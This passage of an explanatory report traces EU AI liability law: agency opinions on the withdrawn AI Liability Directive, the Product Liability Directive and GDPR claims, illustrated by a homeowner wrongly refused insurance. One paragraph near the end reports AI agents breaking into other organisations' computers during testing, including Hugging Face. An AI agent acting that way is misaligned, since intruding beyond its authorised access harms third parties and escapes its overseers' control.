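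The opinion *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, was milder. The EESC appreciated the balance the Commission had struck between victims and developers. It was more worried that judges and companies would interpret the rules differently, and asked for clear definitions and a network of bodies to settle disputes out of court.

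Hacker, by contrast, called the two proposals "half-hearted". A claimant who obtained the training data would still have to pay an expert to search it for a breach that might not be there. Hacker wanted strict liability only for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Credit and insurance scoring inevitably disadvantages some people, so in those cases a court would presume fault and causation unless the company rebutted them. Hacker also wanted such presumptions for systems that are not high-risk, so the homeowner would have benefited whether or not her insurer's system was high-risk.

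The case for a presumption of fault seems strong where only the company can find out what went wrong. But the presumption would not help where nobody was at fault. If the insurer had used a current map, checked its system and still refused the owner by mistake, it could prove that it had been careful, and she would be compensated only if the law imposed liability without fault.

The Commission proposed to review no-fault liability and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law. That deadline was two years after the directive's entry into force, so victims might have waited seven years for a report, and longer for any new law. The EDPS asked for an earlier review but did not propose a date. The EESC suggested three years after entry into force. That may have been too early, because the new rules would have applied for only about a year and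 courts would have decided few cases.

### Claims under data protection law

The proposed Product Liability Directive expressly left data protection law unaffected, but the AI Liability Directive's list of unaffected laws did not mention it. The EDPS wanted it added so that victims could claim under the AI Liability Directive, data protection law, or both. The GDPR has its own right to compensation, which covers non-material damage such as distress. If the insurer had used inaccurate personal data about the homeowner, she might have preferred to sue under the GDPR.

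This was probably the easiest recommendation to accept. The European Commission had already explained that the directive would create no new liability claims and that its tools could also support claims based on other EU laws, including the GDPR. The EDPS was asking lawmakers to write into the directive what the Commission already seems to have intended.

### Claims against the EU's own bodies

The homeowner was suing a private company. If an EU agency's AI system had harmed her, neither directive would have helped. The AI Act applies to EU bodies because it is a regulation and expressly includes them. A directive requires member states to change their national law, and both tools in the AI Liability Directive gave powers and duties to national courts. But damages claims against EU bodies go to the EU's own courts, under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.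 The EDPS asked lawmakers to ensure that people harmed by an EU body's AI system would be no worse off than people harmed by a company's or a national authority's, but did not say how.

Under Article 340, a claimant has to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give individuals rights, actual damage, and a causal link between them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025) summarises a recent example, *Bindl v Commission*. A man living in Germany registered for an event through a Commission website by clicking "Sign in with Facebook", which sent his IP address to Meta in the United States without the required safeguards. The General Court, the EU's lower court, awarded him the €400 he sought for the uncertainty about what would happen to his data. It rejected his claim about transfers to Amazon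 because one connection had gone to a server in Munich and he had caused another to go to the United States himself.

*Bindl* illustrates the legal test and shows that even minor non-material damage can count. But the case did not involve AI, and it illustrates the EDPS's concern poorly because anyone who opened the page could see the Facebook link. A person whom an agency's software has wrongly flagged as a risk may have no such visible evidence.

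A case about the EU's border agency, Frontex, is closer to the problem, although it did not involve AI either. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), a Syrian man, Alaa Hamoudi, said Greek authorities had forced him back to sea in April 2020 while a Frontex plane flew overhead. The police had taken his group's phones. The General Court dismissed his claim because he could not conclusively prove he had been there, and it did not act on his request for Frontex's documents.

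In December 2025 the Court of Justice set that decision aside. It held that the right to an effective remedy would be illusory if victims had to produce conclusive proof that only Frontex was likely to have. Victims need only provide evidence that is detailed, specific and consistent enough to support the claim at first sight. The General Court must then investigate and obtain the relevant information from the agency. Hamoudi's own statement and a press article met this standard. Kunst (2026), in *Frontex before the EU Courts*, writes that this judgment and *WS and Others v Frontex*, decided the same day, also revealed serious flaws in the General Court's approach to causation.

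Article 340 has not changed since the EDPS wrote its opinion, but the *Hamoudi* judgment gives claimants against Frontex something similar to Article 3 of the failed directive. If they present a plausible case, the court obtains the documents. Somebody harmed by an EU body's AI system could argue for the same treatment, since the defendant holds the evidence there too. That argument might fail, because the Court also relied on how vulnerable people are during a pushback. The judgment made it easier to prove what had happened, but not to prove that the agency had committed a serious breach.

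## Why was the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, and what can victims claim now?

When the EDPS issued its recommendations in October 2023, lawmakers had put the AI Liability Directive aside until they finished the AI Act. They agreed on the Product Liability Directive in December 2023. The AI Liability Directive never reached a vote in the parliamentary committee responsible for it.

### Little interest from governments

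Talks resumed in July 2024, when the European Commission sent lawmakers a version that matched the wording of the finished AI Act. National governments only held preliminary discussions in a Council working party and submitted some written comments. Poland, which was to chair the Council from January 2025, was interested in continuing. But Commissioner Jozef Síkela later told Parliament that there was "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward", according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

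Parliament was divided over the proposal but kept working on it. Its Legal Affairs Committee, which was responsible for the text, asked Parliament's research service for a further impact study. Hacker wrote the study, which was published on 19 September 2024 and went well beyond the changes the EDPS wanted. It recommended covering general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots), other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software. It also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and favoured replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability.

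There is a good argument for including ordinary software. Simple programs outside the AI Act's definition of AI can also do serious harm and leave victims with similar problems of proof, as Cristina Frattone pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). But governments that had shown little interest in a narrow directive were unlikely to prefer a broad regulation.

On 28 January 2025, several members of Parliament's Internal Market Committee criticised the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the committee's opinion, wanted to reject the text and see what the Product Liability Directive achieved first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary" and said many stakeholders knew of no case that existing law did not cover. Social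 Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat leading Parliament's work on it, also defended it, but said he would consider dropping it if it added no value.

Hahn's point is true only in a narrow sense. Almost any harm falls under some national liability law, but the Commission proposed the directive because victims of AI might be unable to prove their case under that law.

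### From announcement to withdrawal

On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted its work programme for the year and listed the directive among the proposals it meant to withdraw. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or try another approach. Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said lawmakers could still persuade the Commission to keep a proposal if they committed to working on it. Voss called the plan a "strategic mistake" that would benefit only big technology companies.

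Parliament did not make that commitment. On 20 May the Internal Market Committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee considered a directive premature and unnecessary at this stage, and called on the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejection too. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), on 6 October.

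Parliament could still have asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. On 3 December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee recommended against this by 20 votes to 2 with one abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). MLex reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that the centre-right, to which Voss belongs, was solidly opposed to a challenge. A lawsuit would probably have failed anyway. Frattone expected the Court to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission had failed to justify it properly.

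Both sides said they opposed fragmented rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Voss argued that the withdrawal would leave companies with "a fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems".

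Virkkunen was right that the directive would not have made the law uniform. It left the definition of fault to national law, used vague tests such as "excessively difficult", and let states keep rules more favourable to claimants. But national laws differ without the directive too, so this is a better argument for a regulation than for having no EU law. Peter Craddock, a lawyer who spoke to the IAPP, thought these national differences do not usually change the outcome much. Frattone concluded that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, since businesses would have needed experts in national law with or without the directive.

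### Was it American pressure?

The Commission adopted its work programme on the day that US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. One lawmaker told Euronews (2025) that pressure was coming from "global allies" as well as from industry. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, pointed out that the withdrawal came after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had met Vance at the summit. According to Euronews (2025), Wölken said the Commission had not answered requests for documents about the decision, and he took the Commission to the General Court. Voss mainly blamed industry lobbyists.

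The summit seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the withdrawal, though the timing is suggestive. Governments had been reluctant for more than two years, and the attacks in the Internal Market Committee came two weeks before Vance spoke. The official notice also withdrew about thirty other proposals or groups of proposals, some more than ten years old, and officials can hardly have compiled that list in response to a speech given the same day. A Commission official, Ioana Mazilescu, told the committee on 18 February that the main reason was the difficulty of the file itself, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

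However, the deadlock was not complete. The Commission had updated the text only seven months earlier, Poland wanted to continue work on it, and Voss had planned a draft report for June 2025. American pressure, perhaps applied privately before the summit, may have encouraged the Commission to give up sooner, but it does not explain why Parliament's committees declined to save the proposal over the following months.

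### Worse than no directive?

On 24 July 2025 Parliament published another study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*. According to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), it criticised the withdrawal as likely to lead to fragmented rules, but considered the directive as originally drafted worse than no legislation.

According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the study proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems. A company that provided or used such a system could escape liability only because of *force majeure* (an extraordinary event outside its control) or, possibly, the victim's own recklessness. The law would not cap compensation or limit it to particular kinds of damage.

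This seriously challenges the EDPS's approach. Most of its recommendations would have helped claimants obtain evidence of fault, understand it and connect it to the damage. If the defendant is liable without fault, the claimant needs much less of that evidence, and the study considered specific disclosure rules unnecessary.

But unlike the EDPS's version, the study's proposal would not have helped the refused homeowner, because her insurer's system was not high-risk. Strict liability also seems better suited to accidents than to decisions such as credit and insurance scoring, where the law would still need a way to distinguish wrongful refusals from justified ones.

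### What the Product Liability Directive offers

The EDPS had directed most of its criticism at the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was later withdrawn. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), contains several of the provisions the EDPS wanted, but only for victims of defective products.

| What the EDPS wanted from the AI Liability Directive | What the Product Liability Directive provides |
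| --- | --- |
| Disclosure of evidence about AI systems of every risk level | Yes, if the victim has sued and made the claim plausible (Article 9) |
| Explanations that non-experts can understand | A court can require an "easily understandable" presentation if the cost and effort are proportionate (Article 9) |
| No need to show that proof is "excessively difficult" | Some presumptions have no such condition, but one still does (Article 10) |
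| Consideration of further ways to ease the burden of proof | The victim need not prove fault, but must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, with help from presumptions (Article 10) |
| Data protection law expressly unaffected | Yes (Article 2) |

If the pedestrian whose ankle was broken by a delivery robot shows that it hit her because of an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. If she has established the defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

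The "excessive difficulties" test matters where the failure is harder to trace, such as when a medical app recommends a dangerous dose and nobody can reconstruct why. To rely on a presumption, the patient would have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and that proving it is excessively difficult even after disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The Product Liability Directive's disclosure rule is weaker in one respect than the one in the withdrawn proposal. The proposal would have let victims ask a court for evidence before suing, while the directive leaves that to national law. National rules on disclosure after a suit begins will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to create new documents from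 existing information, whereas Finland's covers only how a company presents evidence it already has.

Shrishak (2023), in *Product Liability Directive*, called the law "a lost opportunity" because victims still have to prove the defect and the causal link. Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, also objected to the development risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Industry owns much of the data and computing power for AI safety research, so this defence could reward companies for not looking thoroughly for defects. The criticism of the burden of proof seems somewhat overstated, given how many presumptions the directive contains. The objection to the defence is harder to answer, although states can depart from the defence under certain conditions, as Finland plans to do.

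The largest gap is in the kinds of damage covered. Victims can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. National law decides whether they can also claim for pain and suffering resulting from such damage. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, or violations of privacy or reputation where none of the listed damage occurs. It also excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work, and companies cannot claim as victims.

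### Where and when it applies

States have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old directive continued to apply to products marketed before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction, and the Official Journal published it in May 2026. An AI system sold in 2025 remains under the old rules, which date from 1985.

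Many states will probably miss the deadline. In late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps but had not published a draft, and five had made no known progress. Sweden's government proposed to apply its new law from 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, and a parliamentary committee backed the bill in November, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

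Delay matters to victims because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. In a state that is late in transposing it, someone injured by a new product has to rely on the existing national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Calls for another law

The debate about AI liability returned in 2026 after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organisations' computers during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI governance, said that several members of Parliament thought such incidents exposed gaps in the law.

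The Product Liability Directive would not fill these gaps. A company like Hugging Face cannot claim under it, and a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

On 22 October 2026 Socialists and Greens in Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, accused them of living on another planet and thought the AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate that Act, had already disagreed with this view in Jahangir's interview because fines punish companies without compensating victims.

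The Commission defended the withdrawal in the October debate, where Síkela cited the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive as existing protection. In November it proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes as a consumer law about manipulative website design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The act does not replace the liability proposal.

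### The refused homeowner today

The extra cost of the homeowner's new policy is a purely financial loss, so product liability will not cover it, even if the insurer developed the software itself and therefore counted as its manufacturer. A medically recognised psychological illness caused by the refusal would be a covered kind of damage, but the homeowner would still have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. That test is awkward to apply to a program that assesses insurance risks.

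The homeowner's best claim is probably under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers purely financial loss as well as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused damage, but that the damage need not be serious. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, later that year, it held that the law presumes that the organisation responsible for the data is at fault unless it proves otherwise. So within data protection law, she already has something close to the reversed burden of proof that the EDPS discussed for AI.

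She would still need to prove a breach of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The wrong risk rating that the insurer attached to her application is probably personal data, although a flood map is not. The insurer might argue that the rating describes a house rather than a person.

She could also rely on Article 22, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect somebody. An insurer may make such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract, but must then let her contest it and have a person review it. An employee's click might not take the refusal outside this rule. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court treated a credit agency's automated score as a decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it. That case involved two separate companies, so its application to an employee and a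 program at the same insurer is uncertain. (Frattone thought courts could have used the same reasoning to narrow the exclusion for human decisions in the withdrawn directive.)

If the refusal counts as an automated decision, the homeowner can ask for an explanation without going to court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people are entitled to learn, in an understandable form, which procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. The explanation could reveal that the insurer used the old map. She would then have to show that the insurer would have accepted her if it had used the correct map, which should be fairly easy if flood risk was the only reason for the refusal.

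The GDPR would not help if the insurer had used accurate data lawfully but had carelessly chosen a bad model. She would then need national fault-based law, and the result could depend on where she lives. Germany's general negligence rule protects interests such as health and property but generally not purely financial ones, whereas French law has no such general exclusion. Even where the law allows her claim, she would have to prove that the insurer was careless and that this led to the refusal, using whatever evidence national procedure lets her obtain. The AI Act's duties can help a court decide how careful a company should have been, but most of them do not apply to a system that is not high-risk.
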